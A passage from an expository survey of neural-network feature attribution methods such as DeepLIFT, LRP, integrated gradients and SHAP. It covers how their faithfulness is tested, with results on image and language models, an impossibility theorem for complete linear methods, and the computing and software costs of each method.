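The scores' failure to match the direction of the effects is probably due in large part to how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged them. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on one review is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. They averaged these signed scores over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset as the background. If a feature has a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.50 in the reviews and 0.52 in the background, its average score is −0.04, although the feature pushes the probe toward "positive". The sign of the average therefore depends mostly on chance differences between the two samples. The probe's raw weights,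 which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

Scores for individual reviews did somewhat better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed one active feature at a time, the correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, the scores distinguished a feature that had changed from one that hadn't 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none large enough to detect.

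## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests have found

Tests of faithfulness check for properties that good scores should have. For example, removing a high-scoring feature should change the output, and changing the network's weights should change the scores. Methods that do well on one test often do badly on another.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order. A good ranking then makes the output rise early, so a larger area is better. For images, researchers call the deletion test pixel flipping. The erasure test that Shrikumar and colleagues ran on handwritten digits in 2017 was a version of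 it.

For example, a model might output 6a + 3b + c − 2d, where all four features equal 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0. The output is then 8, and the correct scores for a, b, c and d are 6, 3, 1 and −2. Each area in the table is the average height of the curve, with the points joined by straight lines.

| Order | Output as features are removed | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
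| a, b, c, d (highest score first) | 8, 2, −1, −2, 0 | 0.75 | 7.25 |
| a, b, d, c (largest absolute score first) | 8, 2, −1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| c, b, a, d (a poor ranking) | 8, 7, 4, −2, 0 | 3.25 | 4.75 |

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 60, 0.3, 0.1 and −50 would give the same areas as the correct scores, so a method can pass the test even if the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

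The two areas add up to 8 in every row because the features don't interact. When features do interact, deletion and insertion can disagree. Suppose the output is 1 if either u or v is present, and w has no effect. The rankings u, v, w and u, w, v do equally well on insertion, since restoring u alone brings the output to 1. On deletion, the output falls to 0 after two removals with the first ranking and after three with the second. This kind of redundancy may partly explain why FastSHAP did better than KernelSHAP at removing regions of small photographs but worse at keeping them.

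### DeepLIFT, gradients and LRP on photographs

In 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* ran pixel flipping on 565 ImageNet photographs, using two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and an image transformer. Each step replaced about 1% of the pixel values with the photograph's mean colour. The flipping score is the average logit over the first 20% of the removals, and a lower score is better.

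The paper also measured localisation, the share of the total absolute score that falls within a pixel-accurate mask of the object. Methods with adjustable settings were tuned separately for each test on 50 other photographs, and the table shows each test's results with the settings tuned for it.

| Method | Flipping, VGG-16 | Flipping, ResNet-50 | On the object, VGG-16 | On the object, ResNet-50 |
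|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.19 | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 5.82 | 0.550 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 9.32 | 5.29 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| LRP-ε | 8.17 | 4.91 | 0.613 | 0.603 |
| LRP-γ | 7.89 | 4.43 | 0.601 | 0.711 |
| LIME | 12.62 | 5.99 | 0.603 | 0.553 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.82 | 5.81 | 0.559 | 0.558 |

In the flipping test, DeepLIFT did better than plain and integrated gradients on both networks, but worse than both LRP rules. It did about as well as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. When only the first 5% of removals were counted, DeepLIFT did clearly better than SmoothGrad on VGG-16, scoring 13.05 against 14.12 (lower is better), so the ranking of these two methods depends on where the test stops.

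The comparison favours LRP somewhat. The researchers tried 7 settings for LRP-ε and 30 for LRP-γ, but only one for DeepLIFT. They always used a black reference for integrated gradients, which was a poor choice in the comparison of references described earlier.

The test also ranked pixels by absolute score, as in the second row of the worked example, so it removed pixels early even when DeepLIFT had correctly scored them as strong evidence against the class. Removing those pixels raises the logit. LRP-γ favours positive weights, so it probably scores fewer pixels this way, and ranking by signed score might have narrowed LRP-γ's lead.

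DeepLIFT wasn't run on the transformer. AttnLRP had the best flipping score there, at 6.12, followed by LRP-γ at 6.40. KernelSHAP scored 7.50 and the plain gradient 8.08.

Localisation is a weaker test of faithfulness, because a classifier may recognise a ship partly by the water around it, and a faithful map would then put some of its score on the water. On the transformer, the paper's own method, tuned for localisation, put 71% of its score on the object, compared with 64% for AttnLRP tuned the same way, but its flipping score was worse (7.48 against 6.43). DeepLIFT's low localisation on ResNet-50 could therefore mean that its scores are noisy or that the network uses the background. Noise is the more likely explanation, because LRP-γ did better on both localisation and flipping.

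### Inputs the network never trained on

A photograph with thousands of scattered grey pixels is unlike any image in ImageNet. When the logit falls, the removed pixels may have been evidence for the class, or the network may respond badly to unusual images. The replacement value therefore affects the result. For example, MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP almost disappeared when blurred pixels replaced the originals.

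One solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learned by filling in masked tokens. Each training text is given a probability between 0 and 1, and each of its tokens is replaced with a mask marker with that probability. The model therefore learns that a marker means it has no information about that position, and a text with masked words resembles its training data.

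On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Its design also routes predictions through human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance.

Masked training doesn't fully solve the problem. A deletion test masks the words that matter most, but training masks are random and seldom remove every informative word from a long text while leaving the rest. REAL-X's predictor had similar difficulty with selections unlike its random training masks. Masked training also doesn't help with the many models that were trained without masks.

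### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test introduced in 2019. The researcher uses the method being tested to score the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top-scoring share with a fixed value. A new network is trained from scratch on the altered training images, and its accuracy is measured on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy can't be due to the test images being unfamiliar. If the method is good, removing its top-scoring pixels should lower accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

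Hooker and colleagues, who introduced ROAR, found that many popular methods did no better on it than random removal on large photograph datasets. This result needs careful interpretation because ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, while an attribution score describes one network.

The earlier table lists one measurement as both u and v. If the original network uses only u, a faithful method gives u all the credit. A new network trained without u learns to use v and is just as accurate, so the faithful method appears to have failed. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's experiment with hidden pixels showed that photographs contain a great deal of such redundancy.

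The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the label. If a method correctly marks the strokes of a handwritten digit and the test replaces them with grey, this leaves a grey digit on a black background, which the new network can read easily. If a method marked scattered background pixels instead, the replaced pixels would not trace the digit, but the digit itself would still be there.

Some tests reverse ROAR's procedure and retrain on only the selected features. A selector can pass such a test by encoding the answer in its choice of features. Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR is also vulnerable to this.

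### Randomising the weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new attribution map with the original. A map that hardly changes can't reveal much about what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed this test, as the first section described.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test with newer implementations. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomisation, so a value near zero means the map changed completely.

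| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| LRP-γ | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 | 0.25 |

DeepLIFT's maps changed a lot but kept some of their original ranking. The plain gradient's maps changed most, although it was among the weaker methods on pixel flipping. The ResNet-50 figures are harder to interpret because that network's normalisation layers kept their trained values.

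Part of the remaining similarity arises because DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP-ε all multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference, and the input doesn't change when the weights do. For example, in a linear model with inputs 0, 1 and 10, weights of 2, 3 and 1 give contributions of 0, 3 and 10, while weights of −1, 2 and 3 give contributions of 0, 2 and 30. The ranking is identical, yet both sets of scores are exactly right for their own model, so failing the test doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful.

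Binder and colleagues raised a related objection in 2023. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, they argued that structure in the input and the scale of the activations survive top-down randomisation, which can keep similarity scores deceptively high. The scores also depend on the similarity measure. KernelSHAP's maps on VGG-16 had a rank correlation of only 0.08, but a measure that compares edges gave 0.87. KernelSHAP scores whole regions, and the software draws their borders from the image before running the network.

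The paper also looked for the stage at which maps become similar. It treated a backward pass as a collection of routes from the output to the pixels and compared how the trained and randomised networks distributed the scores among them. Even when the maps looked alike, the two distributions hardly overlapped, with distances of about 0.94 or more, where 1 means no overlap. So the calculation had changed, and the similarity appeared only when the scores from all the routes were added up at each pixel. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

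Passing the test also proves little. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights would produce a completely different map after the weights were randomised, but neither map would explain anything. The test is most useful for rejecting methods whose maps barely respond to the weights.

### Stability under small changes

If two inputs are nearly the same and the network treats them the same way, their explanations should be similar. *Playing the Network Backward* added noise to each photograph 50 times and recorded the largest change in the map, relative to the size of the original map. A value of 1 means that the change was as large as the map itself. On ResNet-50, the average was 1.45 for the plain gradient, 1.27 for DeepLIFT and 0.63 for the localisation-tuned version of LRP-γ. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule removes the sudden jump in the score at a single ReLU's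 threshold, but evidently doesn't make the explanations stable in a deep network.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extended the idea to other small changes. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ, the drift, is the average distance between the explanation before and after a change. If the explanation doesn't move, the index is 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. Separate versions cover noise in the input, duplicated features, retrained or updated models, shifts in the data, and successive moments in a time series.

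The figures in the published comparison are too inconsistent to rank the methods. For recordings of brain activity with added noise, the drift is 0.998 for DeepLIFT, 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.949 for SHAP, which would put all three at a mediocre reliability of about 0.5. But the same table lists a drift of −0.29 for SHAP on another dataset, and drift is an average distance, which can't be negative. The paper also describes SHAP's explanations as less steady over time than those of integrated gradients, while the table gives SHAP the smaller drift.

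Tests with duplicated features can count a correct attribution as a fault. Sengupta and colleagues copied one channel of a motion sensor and found that integrated gradients gave the original and the copy 0.42 and 0.40, while DeepLIFT gave them 0.38 and 0.36. They consider this splitting a fault because the copy adds no information. But if the network computes 0.5u + 0.5v, where v is a copy of u, splitting the credit equally correctly describes what the network does.

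An explanation can also easily be highly reliable without explaining anything. One that never changes has zero drift and therefore a perfect reliability index. In one of the paper's experiments, the features chosen by this kind of explanation predicted nothing (R² of −0.0002, where 1 is perfect). Gradient×input chose features that predicted well (R² of 0.87), although its reliability over time was only 0.21. Sengupta and colleagues therefore call reliability necessary but not sufficient.

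A faithful explanation needs to be stable only if the network itself is stable. A small change in the input can move a network across a threshold and alter which features it uses, and a faithful explanation must then change too. Stability tests are easier to interpret if they measure how much the network's internal computation changed as well as whether its prediction stayed the same.

### Tokens behind a language model's mistakes

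Tests on language models can start from a real error. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that small Qwen3 models gave to benchmark problems in instruction following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. For each answer, they located the first wrong token and found an alternative that would have led toward a correct answer. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits, which cancels anything that raised both logits equally.

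In one case, the model had to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. It wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The plain gradient gave high scores to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while two versions of LRP emphasised "not allowed" and "commas". The LRP explanations are more plausible, but plausibility alone doesn't make them more faithful.

The researchers therefore masked the top-scoring tokens in 60 randomly chosen cases until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

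| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Cases in which the error disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with attention held fixed | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

AttnLRP's advantage over fixed attention is small, and Tan and colleagues say that either would serve their purpose. The gap between LRP and the gradient is larger. The gradient measures sensitivity rather than support, so it can rank a token that opposes the error as highly as one that causes it. The comparison didn't include DeepLIFT.

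This test counts any change of the top prediction as a success, including a change to another wrong token. Masking words can also disrupt a sentence enough to change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the error. Without a random ranking for comparison, it isn't clear how many words would need to be masked in random order to change the prediction. The cases are also a favourable sample, because the researchers could find a clear pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

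Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model preferred the digit 0 to 1 after calculating that 1.0175^20 is about 1.4. The cause probably lies in the model's arithmetic, and scoring the words in the prompt can't reveal how the model does arithmetic.

### Answers that depend on earlier steps

A language model that reasons in several steps takes its own earlier sentences as input, along with the prompt. If the prompt gives two numbers and the model adds them in its first sentence, its final answer may depend mostly on that sentence. A method that attributes the answer only to the prompt then misses the original numbers.

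*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE, which uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, then follows all the paths of dependence back to the prompt.

Suppose the answer depends on prompt sentence 1 with weight 0.3 and on an intermediate step with weight 0.7, and the step depends on sentence 1 with weight 0.2 and on sentence 2 with weight 0.8. Sentence 1 gets a total score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Sentence 2 gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, but would get 0 if paths through the intermediate step weren't counted.

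The CAGE paper's deletion test replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, highest score first, and measured the probability of the model's original output, where lower is better. On questions that require several facts, with Llama 3 8B, CAGE lowered the average probability from 0.474 to 0.412 when it started from integrated gradients, and from 0.341 to 0.307 when it started from the effect of removing one sentence at a time. CAGE improved the result in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main tables, which covered five starting methods, several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and two deletion measures. DeepLIFT was not among the starting methods.

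Walker and Ewetz also added the line "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems, so that they knew which sentences were relevant. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With Llama 3 3B, CAGE raised coverage from 0.24 to 0.42 for single-sentence removal and from 0.55 to 0.64 for integrated gradients. It improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons.

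The coverage test assumes that the model uses all the relevant sentences about equally. A faithful explanation would score badly if the model reasonably relied more on one of them or reached the answer by a shortcut. Because CAGE removes negative scores, it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

These results are all experimental, so they don't rule out a better method. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some failures are unavoidable for methods with two popular properties, completeness and linearity. Linearity is the earlier axiom that adding two models together adds their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

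According to the theorems, such a method can be no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems apply when the models come from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. They cover three common uses: describing the model's behaviour near an input, detecting spurious features, and recourse, which means advising a person on what to change to get a different decision.

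A small example illustrates the problem. Consider two networks with one input:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose two models, f and g, each take a single feature x, and both output 0 at the reference x = 0 and 2 at the actual input x = 2. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the change in output, so x scores 2 in both models. But near x = 2, f rises as x increases while g falls. Someone who needs a higher output should raise x slightly for f and lower it slightly for g, but can't tell which to do from the score.

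The example extends to models with many features because integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear. The difference g − f is a bump that equals 0 at both the reference x = 0 and the input x = 2 but slopes downward at the input. Its scores must therefore add up to zero, and both methods give zero to every feature the bump does not depend on, so the score of x is also zero. Adding the bump to a larger model changes none of that model's scores against this reference, although it changes how the model responds to x near the input.

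The theorem doesn't strictly cover DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, because the rule's scores depend on how a network computes a function. The one-feature example still applies to the rule, because the example requires only completeness. The example doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives 1 for f and −1 for g.

The theorem shows only that a rich class of models includes misleading ones, and trained networks needn't resemble them. If a network is close to linear between the reference and the input, a complete score indicates the direction in which the output changes near the input. The score of 2 also correctly describes how the output differs from the reference output, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a small change.

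Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than many complex attribution methods. In the example, the two networks output 2.1 and 1.9 at x = 2.1, so the two can be told apart by running them at that point.

### Why the rankings differ

Tests disagree partly because they remove different amounts of the input at once. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP did worse than the plain gradient when *Playing the Network Backward* replaced the top-scoring 1% of pixels at each step (12.82 against 10.96, where lower is better), but better when it replaced square patches 39 pixels wide (6.14 against 6.47). KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a region the same score, so it can't pick out the most important pixels within that region. Adding up scores over a patch makes it less useful to distinguish individual pixels, and also averages out some of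 the noise in the gradient.

Methods also tend to score better on tests that define removal the same way they do. On arithmetic problems with Qwen 3 8B, CAGE had a coverage of 0.58 when it started from integrated gradients and 0.43 when it started from single-sentence removal. On the deletion test, starting from single-sentence removal did better, with an average probability of 0.154 compared with 0.196 for integrated gradients. Single-sentence removal and the deletion test both replace sentences with end-of-text tokens, so the better result may be due to this similarity as much as to a better account of the model's reasoning.

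Other disagreements arise because the tests detect different faults. A constant map is perfectly stable but fails weight randomisation, because it stays the same when the weights change. The plain gradient is highly sensitive to the weights but ranks pixels poorly in deletion tests. Averaging the results into one score would hide these differences, and the score would depend on which tests were included.

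The most informative test of a method for a particular use is usually to make the change it is meant to guide. To test a method for repairing prompts, for example, researchers can edit the highest-scoring words in a sample of failed prompts and check whether this corrects more answers than editing randomly chosen words. A ranking of methods by pixel flipping on photographs is weak evidence about which will repair prompts best.

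## What each method costs

Most of the computation in explaining a prediction is spent running the network, so the number of passes gives a first estimate of the total. The table covers one explanation of one output, where r is the number of references, m the number of integration steps and s the number of masked copies of the input.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What memory has to hold | Access to the model |
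|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1 | 1 | Activations for one input | Gradients |
| LRP | 1 | 1 | Activations for one input | Weights and activations |
| DeepLIFT, one reference | 2 | 1 | Activations for two inputs | Weights and activations |
| DeepLIFT, r references | r + 1 | r | Activations for two inputs, or more if references run together | Weights and activations |
| Integrated gradients | m | m | Activations for every step in the batch | Gradients |
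| LIME, KernelSHAP | s | 0 | Only the layer being computed | Outputs |
| L2X | 1, through the selector | 0 | The selector | Outputs, during training only |
| FastSHAP | 1, through the explainer | 0 | The explainer | Outputs, during training only |

KernelSHAP can need far more than s passes. If it fills in missing features with marginal draws, it runs the model on each subset once per background example. With 2,000 subsets and 100 background examples, this takes 200,000 forward passes. FastSHAP's completeness correction adds one run of the surrogate per input.

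The compute needed for the methods in the first five rows doesn't depend on the number of features, but for exact Shapley values it does. *llmSHAP* (2025) timed exact Shapley values on a language model with 4 to 10 features and found that the running time grew exponentially, even with a cache. When one feature was removed at a time, the running time grew roughly linearly.

Sampling methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP have an advantage when a user wants to explain many classes. Each forward pass returns the scores for every class, so these methods can reuse the same passes, while a gradient method needs another backward pass for each class.

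### From passes to seconds

The number of passes a method makes can be a poor guide to its running time. Kakati and Puhan timed several methods on the smaller VMamba image classifier, using a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

| Method | Seconds per image | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass alone | 0.012 | 0.02 GB |
| Gradient×input | 0.027 | 0.15 GB |
| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 0.20 GB |
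| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 0.191 | 1.18 GB |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 0.54 GB |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | 8.66 | 0.54 GB |
| MambaLIFT, four references together | 3.17 | 2.26 GB |

Gradient×input takes about seven times as much memory as a forward pass alone because the software has to keep the activations for the backward pass. Integrated gradients make 30 times as many passes as gradient×input but take only seven times as long and use eight times as much memory, probably because the card processes several steps in parallel.

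With one reference, MambaLIFT needs only one more forward pass than gradient×input but takes 80 times as long. Kakati and Puhan attribute this mainly to double-precision arithmetic, which they used to check that the scores add up, and to running a separate backward pass for each reference. The separate passes don't explain the gap when there is only one reference. These times are therefore a poor guide to how fast DeepLIFT's rules could run in ordinary precision.

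Integrated gradients are quick on a data-centre GPU. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measured 1.586 milliseconds per step for ResNet-101, a large image classifier, on an Nvidia A100. At that rate, the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended would take 0.03 to 0.48 seconds. A variant that blurs the image at every step took about six times as long per step.

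### The break-even point

Whether training L2X or FastSHAP saves time overall depends on how many explanations the user needs. If training takes T seconds, a sampled explanation takes a seconds and a learned one takes b seconds, the two approaches cost the same after

N = T / (a − b)

explanations. As an illustration, suppose training takes 7,200 seconds, KernelSHAP takes 4 seconds per input and the trained explainer takes 0.01. Then N = 7,200 / 3.99, or about 1,805. For fewer explanations, sampling is cheaper.

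The longer a method trains, the more inputs it has to explain before it saves time overall. FastSHAP needed three days of training on BERT. With the same saving of 3.99 seconds per input, it would take about 65,000 explanations to make up for that time.

The count restarts whenever someone retrains the model, because the old explainer only applies to the old model. In the example, a company that updates its model every week would need about 1,805 explanations a week. KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT can explain the new version immediately.

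The calculation is based on total computing time, not on how long each user waits. If an application must show an explanation within a tenth of a second, a four-second method is too slow, so training may be worthwhile for far fewer than 1,805 inputs.

The break-even point also depends on which method the trained explainer replaces. Panda and colleagues timed explanations of 1,000 small photographs of house numbers on an older graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 1080. FastSHAP took 1.42 seconds, the plain gradient 10.59 and integrated gradients 147.45. FastSHAP thus saves 0.146 seconds per image over integrated gradients but only 0.009 over the gradient. If its training took an hour, it would break even after about 25,000 images against integrated gradients and 390,000 against the gradient. Speed alone is seldom a good reason to replace the gradient with a trained explainer, though a user without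 access to gradients can't use the gradient method at all.

Some explainers also need training data that takes a lot of computation to prepare. Seq2SHAP needs 512 runs of the vision-language model for each training example, about a third of the 1,500 runs that KernelSHAP uses per explanation in Seq2SHAP's speed comparison. A user who prepares 30,000 training examples has to explain roughly 10,000 new inputs before Seq2SHAP saves computation over KernelSHAP, even without counting the training itself.

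### Measured times for trained selectors

In 2018, Chen and colleagues compared the time each method took to explain 10,000 synthetic inputs on a single Nvidia K80 GPU. L2X was the fastest once trained. LIME and KernelSHAP were the slowest, and L2X was much faster than both even when its training time was included. DeepLIFT was slower than gradient and gradient×input, probably because TensorFlow had a built-in routine for gradients but not for DeepLIFT's multipliers.

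That hardware is now old, and the networks were small. Ellinson and colleagues published newer times in 2026, also for small synthetic datasets, measured on a machine with two Nvidia L4 GPUs. These times include training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Total time |
|---|---|
| L2X | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 76 seconds |
| LIME | 10 minutes 54 seconds |
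| INVASE | 78 minutes 52 seconds |

They also list 2 seconds for SHAP, but this is the time for TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that works only on decision trees. It doesn't measure the speed of KernelSHAP on a neural network.

LIME averages about 0.065 seconds per input. At that rate, L2X takes less total time than LIME after roughly 50 explanations, REAL-X after 1,200 and INVASE after 72,000. These figures are rough because the totals don't separate training from explanation. L2X's short total time is also less of an advantage because it missed many relevant features in this experiment.

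Ellinson and colleagues attribute INVASE's slowness to its reinforcement learning, but its settings also contribute. INVASE made 10,000 passes through the training data, compared with 500 for REAL-X and Hide&Seek. Each pass took about 0.47 seconds for INVASE and 0.15 for REAL-X, so most of the 62-fold difference in their training time comes from the number of passes. INVASE's networks are also larger, with about 100,000 adjustable weights, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 3,000 for Hide&Seek.

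Users usually need more than one training run to choose the penalty on selected features. In a test on California housing data, Ellinson and colleagues tried nine penalties for each of INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek. Nine INVASE runs at 79 minutes each would take almost 12 hours.

When a method trains quickly, researchers can use the time saved to train several models and get better selections. On the synthetic data with 100 features, Ellinson and colleagues trained ten Hide&Seek models, each on a random 90% of the features, and averaged their masks. The F1 score rose from 90 to 100 on XOR and from 66 to 73 on the dataset that switches between XOR and orange skin.

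### Large language models

Each token of a language model's answer is a separate output to explain, so integrated gradients with 16 steps needs 3,200 forward and 3,200 backward passes for a 200-token answer.

Memory is also a constraint. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used 16 steps in batches of eight to fit the calculation for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a 48 GB card. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it used an 80 GB card and stored each weight in 4 bits.

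The extra passes that integrated gradients requires brought little benefit in the tests. Averaged over five datasets, its faithfulness scores differed from those of gradient×input by at most 0.014 on either of the two smaller models. Sixteen steps may have been too few for such large models.

Running times differ more when the methods score internal components, because activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues measured 5,371 seconds for activation patching and 129 seconds for LTP, their backward-propagation method, with similar peak memory.

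Even with gradient methods, a research project can take a very large amount of computing time. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) used about 4,400 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, mostly to explain how well language models' activations predict recordings of brain activity. For one 7-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients took 118 hours on that task and less than two hours to explain the model's next-word predictions on the same dataset. The brain task probably took longer because a brain recording covers many locations, which means more outputs to explain.

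The same project spent 1,890 hours on gradient×input and 1,148 on integrated gradients. Gradient×input needs fewer passes per explanation, so the two totals probably cover different amounts of work and don't show which method is faster.

### Custom rules and software

Programming time is harder to measure than computing time, but it can determine which method a user chooses. Gradient×input and integrated gradients work on any new architecture that the software can differentiate. LRP and DeepLIFT need a suitable rule for every kind of operation. For MambaLIFT, Kakati and Puhan had to write rules for products, normalisation and the recurrent layers, then check that the scores added up at 138 points in the smaller network and 194 in the larger one.

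Ready-made packages save this work for common layers. Koenen and Wright compared six of them, including their own R package, innsight. The table shows what each package could do in the version they tested, such as Captum 0.6.0 or SHAP 0.44.0.

| Package | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Rescale only | Yes | Yes | Basic and ε rules |
| SHAP | Only within DeepSHAP | Yes | Only as expected gradients | No |
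| Kundaje Lab's DeepLIFT | Rescale and RevealCancel | No | Yes | No |
| Zennit | No | No | Yes | Basic, ε and αβ rules |
| iNNvestigate | No | No | Yes | Basic, ε and αβ rules |
| innsight | Rescale and RevealCancel | Yes | Yes | Basic, ε and αβ rules |

Captum, SHAP and Zennit use hooks, functions that replace the derivative of an operation while the ordinary backward pass runs. The other three first build a copy of the network that contains the attribution rules. Hooks avoid this copying but make RevealCancel difficult to add.

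Speed depended heavily on the package. In Koenen and Wright's tests, which added layers to fully connected networks, innsight took 10 to 15 times as long as Captum and Zennit, while iNNvestigate and Kundaje Lab's code were slower than innsight by at least a similar factor. The tests ran on a single processor thread and excluded, as far as possible, the time spent copying the network. All the packages still finished within a few seconds.

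Packages that offer the same method don't always give the same scores. Koenen and Wright ran them on 1,600 small untrained networks, and most results agreed to within a millionth. But DeepSHAP scores differed in networks with max-pooling layers, because SHAP treats those layers differently from Captum and innsight. Integrated gradients scores also differed slightly, because Kundaje Lab's code takes the gradient at the midpoint of each step and innsight takes it at the end.

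A package may also apply a different rule from the one the user requested. If a normalisation layer comes between a convolution and its activation function, innsight uses Rescale for that activation even if the user chose RevealCancel. Both rules satisfy completeness, so adding up the scores wouldn't reveal the switch.
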